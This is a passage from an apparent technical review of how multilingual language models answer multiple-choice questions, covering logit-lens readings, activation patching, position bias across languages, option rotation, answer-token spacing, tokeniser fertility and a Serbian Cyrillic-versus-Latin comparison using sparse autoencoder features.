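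Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X. With these letters, the logit lens on two of their three models sometimes showed high scores for A to D first, and for the letters in the prompt only in later layers. One explanation is that the model represents the chosen option's position in the list and maps it to the usual letters before switching to those in the prompt. If the same thing happens when a Russian prompt labels its options with Cyrillic letters, a Latin "B" halfway through the model would look like evidence that the model uses English as an intermediate step, although it only stands for the second option.

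The labelling step can also fail by itself. All the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could name the colour in free text every time, but some did poorly when they had to give its letter. A model that gives the wrong letter in Swahili could have the same problem, even if it understood the question. Asking the colour questions in Swahili would be an easy way to check.

### What happens when the signals are copied

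To see whether the model uses these signals, Wong and colleagues also patched the states. Suppose that white is option A and grey is option B in the donor run. The receiving run exchanges either the two letters or the two texts, which makes B the correct answer. They measured how far a patch brought the donor's answer back:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{receiving}}}{\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{receiving}}}$$

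Each $\ell$ is the model's score for the donor's answer letter, here A. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the score.

They patched the state at the end of each of the two swapped options, copying either the whole state or only the one number that the correctness probe reads from it. They paired the options either by text, copying from "white" to "white", or by letter, copying from A to A.

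| What they copied | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, texts exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness score, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness score, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

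Copying the correctness score from one run to another shifts the model's answer when the options are matched by letter, but has almost no effect when they are matched by text. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is tied to the letter, but a correctness score containing no letter information would give the same pattern. White is the right answer in both runs, so its score is already high in the receiving run, and copying it from white to white changes little. Copying from A to A gives white's high score to grey, which is option A in the receiving run, so the model leans towards grey.

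The whole-state patches matched by text are more informative about letters. Copying the whole state from white to white makes the model favour A, although white is now option B. Only the letters have changed places, so the copied state must have brought the old letter with it. Each option's own letter is therefore available early, at the end of that option, while the winning option's letter forms late. Llama's score of 0.18 doesn't fully fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues suggest that a whole state clashes with the text around it when that text has changed, but Qwen scored 0.91 in the same condition.

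They also patched the part of the state that the four-way probe uses. This had a negligible effect at the end of the options and at the word "Answer", and a strong effect only at the final opening bracket. The probe can therefore read the winning option early, but that early record doesn't directly control the output. It may be a by-product, or the model may go back to the individual options when it needs the answer. The evidence that the model has settled on an option by the end of the list therefore comes mostly from the probes. The patches support two narrower claims, that the correctness of each option matters and that the state at the last token controls the letter.

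### Is there a "correct answer feature"?

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Their method breaks the model's internal states into features, which are directions that tend to stand for one recognisable thing. "Correct answer" features were active on 1945, and a small group of attention heads at the end of the prompt used them to find option B. When the researchers weakened these features on B and added them to A or C, the model's answer shifted accordingly. This is direct evidence that the model uses these features to choose its answer, though it comes from a single question.

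A LessWrong post, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that a feature marking an option as correct can't be the main way models answer multiple-choice questions. A model reads from left to right, so its state at the end of an option can't reflect anything that comes later. If the question is which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first option as correct before it has read the second. And if the options come before the question, the model can't evaluate any of them as it reads them.

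The post tests the second case. It uses three pairings of a Llama model and a question type, each with accuracy above 90% in both orders. For example, Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct scored 98.6% on ARC-Easy with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For each order, the author listed the attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct letter. The two lists were nearly identical, with the same heads at the top. Since a correct-answer feature is impossible with the options first, the author infers that models mainly use something else in both orders.

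The impossibility argument is sound, but it only shows that there must be a second way to answer. The overlap in heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because heads with a direct effect on the output are the ones that produce the letter. On the two-stage account, these heads belong to the labelling step, which both orders need, so they could overlap even if the choice reaches them by different routes. The author accepts that the method could miss indirect effects like this. The three pairings were also chosen from cases where putting the options first reduced performance only slightly. In another pairing, Llama 3.1-8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2%.

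*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) supports the view that judging options while reading them matters. Moving a question's accompanying passage from the beginning of the prompt to after the options lowered scores by more than 14 percentage points across many models and datasets. The paper attributes the drop to the same left-to-right restriction, since the model can no longer use the passage when it processes the options.

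The two positions conflict less than the post's title suggests. Models can probably score options as they read them, and do so when the question comes first, but some can also answer without doing so. How much models rely on the feature in ordinary prompts is still disputed. Removing it across many questions and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a better test than comparing lists of heads. In parallel questions, the passage and question should come before the options in every language, because the model might have to answer in a different way if one language's template used a different order.

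### What a matching state can mean across languages

In *From Representation to Choice*, Bhatt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave multilingual models aligned questions from a translation of MMLU and tracked the models' internal states from the first token to the answer. They report that the languages share "highly similar activation spaces" that diverge subtly as the decision passes through the layers. Such similarity could come from the answer's letter or its position in the list, so both have to be ruled out before treating it as shared meaning.

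Subtracting the similarity of unrelated questions, as in the basic design, doesn't fully remove the effect of shared answer letters. Two translations with the same option order always have the same correct letter, while two unrelated questions with four options share it only about a quarter of the time. Suppose that sharing a letter adds 0.08 to the cosine similarity of two last-token states, and that meaning adds nothing. Translations would gain 0.08 and unrelated pairs 0.02 on average. The remaining 0.06 would look like evidence of a space shared across languages.

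Reading the state earlier doesn't solve this either. At the end of the options, Wong and colleagues found the winner's place, which is also the same in every language if the order is. A better remedy is to give the options a different order in each language and compare four kinds of pairs:

| Pair of states, one English and one French | If the state holds a letter or place | If the state holds the meaning |
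|---|---|---|
| Same item, same correct letter | Similar | Similar |
| Same item, different correct letter | Different | Similar |
| Different item, same correct letter | Similar | Different |
| Different item, different correct letter | Different | Different |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the explanations, and a study that keeps one option order never produces the second row. The third row uses the same idea as the same-letter control in patching. Real states will usually encode both the chosen answer and its letter, so the useful result is how the balance between them changes from layer to layer. If Wong and colleagues are right, the letter should dominate at the last token in the late layers in any language. But they tested only English, and the letter might form earlier or later in a language in which the model is weaker.

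### Models that favour some places more in some languages

A state might encode the position of the correct option, but that position can also change the model's answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in five languages in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They asked each MMLU question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and compared the model's accuracy across positions. They used about 14,000 questions in English and 1,425 in each of the other languages, and told the models to think step by step before answering. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

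| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Qwen3-30B's accuracy barely changes with the position of the correct option in English, but it changes a lot in Japanese. With 1,425 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three points, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are far beyond that. The large gaps also appear in different languages for different models. Qwen3-32B has one only in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 has one in Chinese. Scoring could explain part of this if the exact-match check rejected the form of some answers, and did so more often for some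 letters than for others. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy is nearly even across positions in all five languages.

These figures may understate the bias in research on internal states, where the model usually has to give its letter immediately. In English, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points when it answered directly and 2.7 when it reasoned first. For Qwen3-30B, the gaps were 8.6 and 3.4 points. Adding five worked examples to the direct prompt raised Qwen3-30B's gap to 19.8 points, so adding examples doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Li and colleagues don't report direct answers in the other languages.

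Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position of Uncertainty* that position bias comes mostly from the model rather than the language. They tested models in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, varying the position of the relevant passage among several others, not the order of the answer options. Llama3 8B generally did best when the passage came first, while Qwen2.5-7B usually did best when it came last.

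But a bias can have the same direction in every language and still differ in size, which is enough to distort a comparison between languages. Without relevance scores in the prompt, moving the passage from first to last place lowered Llama3 8B's score by 2.1 points in English and 8.5 in Hindi. The English and Hindi questions came from different datasets, so language may not fully explain the gap.

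In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 models on 12 mostly English benchmarks and measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model chose a different option when the order changed. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. So if a model is less certain in Swahili than in English, the same mild bias toward A will change more of its Swahili answers.

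### Why the same order does not cancel the bias

It is tempting to think that using one option order in every language makes the bias drop out of the comparison. That works only if the bias has the same effect in each language. Write the model's score for option $o$ in language $\ell$ as

$$s_\ell(o, \pi) = c_\ell(o) + b_\ell(\pi(o))$$

where $c_\ell(o)$ is the support the option gets from its content, $\pi(o)$ is its place in the list, and $b_\ell$ is a bonus for that place. With the same order in English and Arabic, the difference between the two scores still contains $b_{\text{ar}}(\pi(o)) - b_{\text{en}}(\pi(o))$, which is zero only if the bonuses are equal.

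In an invented example, a model is asked which animal lays eggs, and its content scores are the same in English and Arabic: hen 4, cow 3, dog 1, horse 0. The model has no position bias in English, but in Arabic it adds 2 to the score of the second option. If both versions list the options in the order hen, cow, dog, horse, the English scores are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the model picks the hen. The Arabic scores are 4, 5, 1 and 0, and it picks the cow. The Arabic error looks like a transfer failure, although the content scores are the same and only the position bias differs.

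The next step is to rotate the options, moving each one down a place and the last one to the top. After four rounds, every option has been in every place once.

| Arabic order | Hen | Cow | Dog | Horse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen, cow, dog, horse | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Cow |
| Horse, hen, cow, dog | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hen |
| Dog, horse, hen, cow | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Hen |
| Cow, dog, horse, hen | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Hen |
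| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Hen |

Each option has received the bonus once, so each average is 0.5 above its content score. The differences between the options' averages are the same as in English, and the false transfer failure no longer appears.

The researcher has to average the scores. Counting only correct answers gives the model three out of four in Arabic and four out of four in English. That is fairer than the original comparison, which gave zero in Arabic and one in English, but it still shows a gap between the languages that is absent from the content scores.

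A common shortcut is to ask the question only in the original order and in reverse, which takes fewer runs than using four orders but isn't always enough. This pairs the first place with the last and the second with the third, so it removes a preference that changes steadily from A to D, but not a preference for both places in a pair. In the example, the reversed order gives the bonus to the dog, and the hen and the cow end up tied at an average of 4.

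Rotation also gives a way to describe the bias in each language without an answer key. If a model always chooses the same text, its four answers fall once on each letter. Only the questions with flips can make some letters more common than others, and Ok and colleagues show that

$$\text{std}(f) = \text{FL} \cdot \text{std}(g)$$

Here $f$ is the share of all answers that falls on each letter, $g$ is the same share among the questions with flips, FL is the flip rate, and std is the standard deviation across letters. Suppose a model flips on 10% of English questions with $\mathrm{std}(g) = 0.20$, and on 40% of Arabic questions with $\mathrm{std}(g) = 0.05$. The overall bias, $\mathrm{std}(f)$, is then 0.02 in both languages. In English a strong letter preference affects few questions, while in Arabic the model is often unsure and its changed answers are spread more evenly across the letters.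 Anyone who compares internal states should report both the flip rate and $\mathrm{std}(g)$, because the Arabic states would be less stable even though the overall bias is equal.

### What rotation leaves in place

Rotating the options changes each answer's letter and position together. The second option is always B, so rotation can't show whether a model favors the letter B or the second position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D on a test for teachers when the correct answer was moved through all four positions, but the experiment couldn't distinguish avoiding the letter from avoiding the end of the list. Li and colleagues' figures have the same ambiguity.

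Reassigning the letters while keeping the texts in place, as in Wong and colleagues' test, separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. A model that favours B will switch to whichever text now carries that letter, while one that favours the second position will keep choosing the same text. Giving each text every combination of position and letter takes 16 runs per question. For Belebele's 900 questions in ten languages, that is 144,000 runs, compared with 36,000 for rotation alone and 9,000 for a single order. A random sample of the 16 versions, balanced over the whole set of questions, is usually a sensible compromise.

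Reassigning the letters can produce a list that starts with C and goes on to A, and the model may react to this unusual order. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters, the pattern of states at Qwen3-8B's letter tokens changed substantially, while Llama's depended more on the order of the list. Using letters such as Q, Z, R and X avoids a scrambled alphabet, but these letters are rare as labels. With either method, the researcher should check that accuracy on an easy task holds up and that the tokeniser treats the new letters like the old ones in every language.

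The bonus in the example was fixed for each place, but real biases can depend on the question, the length of the options or what came just before, and averaging then removes only part of them. Rotation also mostly preserves which option follows which. In three of the four orders above, the cow comes directly after the hen. Since a model processes each option in the context of the earlier ones, this could affect its answer, and only a more varied selection from the 24 possible orders would prevent it. Some questions can't have their options reordered, for example when one reads "both A and B".

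A stable answer may also be wrong. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Those questions are still useful for studying transfer failures, because the model chooses the same wrong option wherever it appears. A question that the model gets wrong in Arabic in only one of four orders is much less useful, because patching in the state from the English version might appear to repair a failure of understanding when changing the option order would also have corrected the answer.

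## Tokens and scripts: an answer-letter test and a Serbian two-alphabet test

Rotating the options controls for the answer's letter and position, but two translations of a question are still different token sequences. Multiple choice reduces this difference only at the end of the prompt, where every version has the same final token and the same four answer letters, so researchers don't have to score whole option texts of unequal length. The passage, question and options still differ in how many tokens they take and where the text is split, and even the ending is not completely uniform.

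### One space before the answer letter

Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so "D" and " D" are different tokens with different vectors. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. A researcher can end the prompt with a space and look up the probability of "D", or leave out the space and look up " D". Both methods appear in published studies and standard evaluation programs.

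*Mind the Gap* (2025), which is unrelated to Peter and colleagues' similarly titled audit, compared the two conventions in 15 open models on MMLU. All 15 scored higher when the space was part of the answer token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13. The gains were only 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, but they moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. The same Qwen model gained 11.7 points on one of five other tests.

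The researchers also measured calibration, which is good if a model that gives its answers a probability of 70% is right about 70% of the time. They sorted the answers into ten bins by the model's confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The error fell in 12 of the 15 models when the space was part of the answer token. In Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

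For other languages, there are results from only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives percentages for MMLU and its translations.

| Language | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 54.0 | 56.5 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| German | 52.9 | 55.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| French | 53.2 | 56.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
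| Hindi | 41.8 | 45.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Chinese | 47.6 | 51.9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

Joining the space helps in every language, but most in Hindi and Chinese. The gap between English and Chinese is 13.9 points with a separate space and 12.0 with a joined one, so almost two points of the apparent language gap come from how the prompt ends. Joining the space in English but separating it in Chinese would widen the gap to 16.3 points. Calibration also matters because many patching experiments report changes in an answer's probability. With a separate space, those probabilities are much less reliable in Chinese than in English.

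It isn't obvious why joining the space to the letter works better. The tokeniser would normally cut "Answer: D" this way, so a likelier explanation than copying from the option list is that the model has rarely seen a lone space followed by a letter. The list contains "D" without a space, so copying should favour a separate space. Joining the space worked better anyway, and it still did when the researchers put a space before each letter in the list. They didn't record internal states, so it's unclear whether the letter also forms at a different layer. The last-token state is at the colon when the space is joined and at the space when it is separate, so a study that mixes the two conventions compares different positions.

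It therefore makes sense to check token numbers, not just the visible text, before comparing languages. The tokens of the ending should be identical in every language, and so should the four answer tokens, including those used for the logit lens and in any worked examples. The Cyrillic letters А, В and С look just like the Latin A, B and C but are different characters, and a translator with a Russian keyboard could easily type them. Chinese text often uses a wider colon with no space after it. Some tokenisers also merge a full stop with the line break that follows, which matters when reading states at the end of each option, as Wong and colleagues did.

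Sometimes a different label avoids the problem. Llama 3.1 always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so numbering the options gave the same accuracy, 62.2%, under both conventions. Wong and colleagues end their prompts with an open bracket, which avoids the question of whether to put a space before the label. Both remedies leave the English word "Answer" in the prompt, which can have its own effect.

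### Counting tokens per word

Fertility measures how finely a tokeniser cuts up a language. It is the number of tokens divided by the number of words, $F = T/W$. Suppose a tokeniser cuts the question about the hen like this in English and Serbian (the cuts are invented):

```
Which | animal | lays | eggs | ?
Koja | živ | ot | inja | nosi | ja | ja | ?
```

The English question has 5 tokens for 4 words, a fertility of 1.25. The Serbian one has 8 tokens for 4 words, a fertility of 2.

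Real differences can be about this large. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 parallel sentences through Gemma 3's tokeniser. The English sentences averaged 21.4 words and 26.3 tokens, or roughly 1.2 tokens per word. The Serbian sentences, written in Cyrillic, averaged 20.1 words and 45.0 tokens, or roughly 2.2 tokens per word.

For parallel questions, token counts are probably more useful than fertility. The Serbian sentences have 1.7 times as many tokens as the English ones, but their fertility is 1.8 times as high, because Serbian uses fewer words. In Swahili, one verb can contain the subject, tense and object, so fertility exaggerates the difference more. Fertility is also undefined in languages such as Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Tokens per character is a common substitute, but a Chinese character carries far more meaning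 than a Latin letter, so this measure makes Chinese look more fragmented than it is.

### Fertility and wrong answers

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, asked whether models do worse in languages with high fertility. They tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in five subjects that native speakers had translated into 16 African languages. They fitted a line for accuracy against fertility for each subject and each of the ten models with a public tokeniser.

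All 50 lines sloped downwards. Individually, 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running 50 tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. The relationship was strongest in microeconomics and geography and weakest in global facts, where DeepSeek R1's slope was nearly zero.

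All 50 lines slope down, but they are far from 50 independent results because every line runs through the same few languages. If the high-fertility languages are also the ones models are weakest in, all the lines will slope down whether or not fertility is the cause. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training data.

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) entered fertility into a statistical model alongside the main competing explanations, including a language's resources, script, family and distance from English. They also included how closely a language model's middle-layer states in that language resemble its English ones. The data covered seven language models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages. Fertility had no clear effect on average. But on the group of benchmarks that includes Belebele, the effect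 of a one-standard-deviation rise in fertility varied between language models, typically by about 6 points of accuracy in either direction. That group also includes school mathematics, so the figure may not hold for Belebele alone.

Similarity to English was the best predictor of accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 6.5 more points of accuracy on knowledge tests and 9.4 more on the group that includes Belebele. This makes the lack of a fertility effect harder to interpret, because cutting words into more pieces may lower accuracy by making the internal states less like the English ones. In a statistical model that accounts for both, the estimate for similarity would then include part of fertility's effect.

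### Fertility and internal states

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) provide some evidence for that link in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. In Qwen3-32B, they averaged the states in which the model answers as an ordinary assistant and subtracted the average of those in which it plays a role, such as a soldier or an alien. This gave them a direction that separates the two kinds of answer. They repeated this in 31 languages, and the cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish.

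Languages with more tokens per character had directions less like the English one, with a correlation of −0.88. But such languages also tend to have less text on the web, so Yoo and colleagues fitted both together:

$$\text{similarity}_\ell = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{share}_\ell + \beta_2\,\text{fertility}_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

Here, share is the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. The estimates are $\beta_1 = 0.49$ and $\beta_2 = -0.43$, both clearly different from zero. Only the share of web text mattered for the length of the direction, which shows how far apart the two averages are.

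So fertility may have some connection with similarity beyond the amount of text, but −0.43 could easily overstate it. Common Crawl is only a rough stand-in for Qwen's training data, which isn't public, so controlling for it removes only part of the effect of training data, and the rest can be misattributed to fertility. Yoo and colleagues also averaged states over all tokens of each answer, so languages with more word fragments contributed more states from partway through a word. A last-token state doesn't have that problem, and its link with fertility could be weaker.

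### Why training data gets in the way

Most tokenisers start from characters or bytes and merge the sequences that occur most often in their training text. A language with little text gets few merges, so its words stay in pieces, and the model also has little text to learn what those pieces mean. Few languages have plenty of text but poor tokenisation, or little text but good tokenisation, so comparing more languages doesn't help much to separate the two effects.

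In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 54 models of 1.27 billion parameters on the same mixture of 31 languages, each with a different tokeniser. Within a language, models whose tokenisers had higher fertility generally predicted text less well. This looks like an effect of fertility itself, although part of it disappeared when they accounted for how much text each model had seen in its fixed number of tokens.

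Meister and colleagues then gave languages with little text a larger share of the tokeniser's training data, which should have produced more merges for those languages. The models got worse at predicting them, especially Tamil, which had received the largest share. They suspect that there was too little Tamil text for the model to learn good vectors for the additional tokens. The decline for Tamil was about half as large when the model never saw the same document twice.

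If that is right, the effect of fertility depends on the amount of data, so no single correction for fertility would work for every comparison of languages. These models were also too small to answer Belebele questions better than chance, so the result concerns predicting text, not choosing answers.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested whether 29 tokeniser measures, including fertility, predict benchmark scores. They analysed 159 small models in nine languages, from three collections in which the models differ mainly in their tokeniser. None of the measures predicted scores reliably, and for almost all of them the direction of the relationship changed from task to task. Tokenisers still made a difference, with average scores varying by 4.5 points in one collection of 14 models.

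Researchers can at least hold a language's share of the training text constant by comparing parallel questions within that language. Some of Belebele's 900 Swahili questions will need many more tokens than their English originals, and others only a few more. If the model's internal states differ more from the English ones on the questions that need many more tokens, Swahili's overall share of the data can't be the reason. Rare words could still explain the difference, since they break into more tokens and are also harder to understand.

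### The same sentence in two alphabets

Serbian allows a stricter comparison because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A program can turn "животиња" into "životinja" (animal) by fixed rules, so the alphabet and the tokens change while the language, the words and the meaning stay the same.

Karne started with 300 English sentences from FLORES+, a successor to the translation set behind Belebele, and their professional translations into Serbian and Russian. The program converted the Serbian Cyrillic to Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each sentence in every language and script. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the others. Each sentence also had an unrelated partner sentence of similar length. The full set has 3,600 texts.

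Karne compared the states through sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how active the feature is. Only a few of the $a_i$ are nonzero for any text, so each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Olympic athletes.

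For every layer of Gemma-3-27B, Karne listed the features active at the last token of each text. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

If two texts activate 60 features each and have 40 in common, there are 80 different features altogether and the overlap is 0.5.

| Texts compared | What changes | Average overlap across layers |
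|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.66 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.34 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne compares this peak with the average of 0.13 for random pairs, which slightly overstates the difference. Comparing averages is fairer, and the paraphrases' average of 0.34 is still more than twice that of random pairs.

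Comparing the first and third rows separates the effect of script from that of language. Changing the alphabet preserves more of the features than changing the language does, even though Serbian and Russian are related. However, the Russian sentences also use different words, and rewording alone lowers the overlap to 0.66 in English, so some of the drop to 0.50 may come from wording.

Cyrillic also uses more tokens per word than Latin (2.3 versus 2.0). Karne found that sentences with a larger difference in token count had less feature overlap between their two versions, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. The check covers only the number of tokens, not where words are split. Still, the two versions share hardly any word tokens, so an overlap of 0.73 suggests that most of these features don't depend on particular tokens.

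Results are worse in the later layers than on average. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. At layer 16 of 62, these features were inactive for about 21% of the matching Serbian sentences in either alphabet. At layer 53, the figure was 25.6% in Latin and 34.6% in Cyrillic. Since the two versions have the same meaning, Karne suggests that the model has seen less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin. But the Cyrillic version also has more tokens, so fertility and training data are again confounded, even within a single language.

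*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Replacing a language's usual script with Latin letters almost completely changed the set of units associated with that language. The two findings can both be true. Units selected for responding to one language may well depend on how that language looks, while Karne counted every active feature, including those for content. Serbian is also unusual in having two standard alphabets. In many other languages, text in Latin letters is less common and its spelling less consistent, so changing the script may also make the text less familiar to the model.

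### Two alphabets in a multiple-choice question

Karne's texts are single sentences, and the model doesn't have to answer anything. To apply the design to multiple choice, a researcher could convert the passage, question and options of Belebele's Serbian version and leave the template and answer letters alone:

```
Question: Која животиња носи јаја?
A. кокошка
B. крава
Answer:
```

```
Question: Koja životinja nosi jaja?
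A. kokoška
B. krava
Answer:
```

The biggest advantage is that any translation error appears in both the Latin and Cyrillic versions. If the model answers the Latin version correctly and the Cyrillic one wrongly, the cause must therefore be the script or something that comes with it, such as the number of tokens or the amount of training text in that alphabet. The Russian version of the question changes the language but keeps nearly the same alphabet as the Serbian Cyrillic version, and a reworded Serbian question provides the paraphrase baseline.

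The random partner should be chosen more carefully than in Karne's experiment. It should be an unrelated question with the same correct answer letter, and the options should appear in a different order in each alphabet, so that a shared letter or position isn't mistaken for shared meaning.

The conversion should start from the Cyrillic text, because "nj" in Latin letters can stand for one Cyrillic letter or two. The program also has to skip any text already in Latin letters. Converting the whole prompt from Latin to Cyrillic would change the answer letter "A" into the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, so the answer tokens would differ between the two versions.

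## Reading answers from intermediate layers in many languages

Serbian's two alphabets allow a clean comparison, but few languages have two. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave up some of that control to cover far more languages and learn how models treat languages in general. They asked six models parallel questions and read the intermediate layers with the logit lens. They conclude that models are less accurate and less consistent across languages when they process a question in a space specific to its language instead of a shared one. The pattern is real, but some of their measures don't distinguish shared processing from simpler explanations.

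### How Lim, Aji and Cohn compared languages

The models were Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). The questions came from a human translation of MMLU in 15 languages, a machine translation of HellaSwag in 10, and Belebele. Every prompt had an English instruction and four options labelled A to D, and ended with "Answer:".

The probabilities of the four letters give a ranking of the options in each language. Lim, Aji and Cohn measured consistency as Spearman's rank correlation between two languages' rankings:

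$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_o d_o^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_o$ is the difference between option $o$'s ranks in the two languages, and $n$ is the number of options. With four options, the formula simplifies to $1 - \sum_o d_o^2/10$. Identical rankings score 1, and reversed rankings score −1.

They also measured how far right answers in one language carry over to another (positive transfer) and how far wrong answers do (negative transfer). In their simplest form, for languages $x$ and $y$, these are

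$$\text{tr}^+ = P(\text{right in } y \mid \text{right in } x), \qquad \text{tr}^- = P(\text{same wrong option in } y \mid \text{wrong in } x)$$

For the intermediate layers, they used the logit lens on the texts of the options instead of the letters. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the options in the prompt's language with that of their English translations:

$$R^{(j)} = \log \frac{p^{(j)}(\text{native option texts})}{p^{(j)}(\text{English option texts})}$$

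If $R^{(j)}$ is above zero, layer $j$ leans towards the prompt's language, and if it is below zero, towards English.

### Small models lean towards English, large ones less so

In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, the early and last layers leaned towards the prompt's language, and the middle layers towards English. In Gemma 27B, the native texts overtook the English ones at layer 22 and stayed ahead. Lim, Aji and Cohn report a similar change at layer 4 in Qwen 7B and layer 40 in Qwen 32B.

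They attribute this to size, arguing that a larger model has room for a separate space for each language. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 7B is smaller than Gemma 9B but behaves like the large models. Qwen's developers tuned it on instructions in many languages, which may matter as much as the number of parameters.

A plot of the states for 50 Belebele questions showed a similar contrast. In Gemma 9B, the states grouped by language in the early layers, mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38, and split into Latin and non-Latin scripts at the end. Yoruba was the last to overlap with the other languages and never did so fully. In Gemma 27B, the languages overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated more sharply.

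The lens also gave a rough answer to each question, which was the option text with the highest probability. These answers were noisy but more accurate than guessing in the higher layers. The English option texts usually gave better answers than the native-language ones. Lim, Aji and Cohn then asked whether the languages that leaned furthest from English also had the worst results. The table gives the correlation between a language's log ratio and its consistency with the other languages.

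| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.4 | −0.9 |

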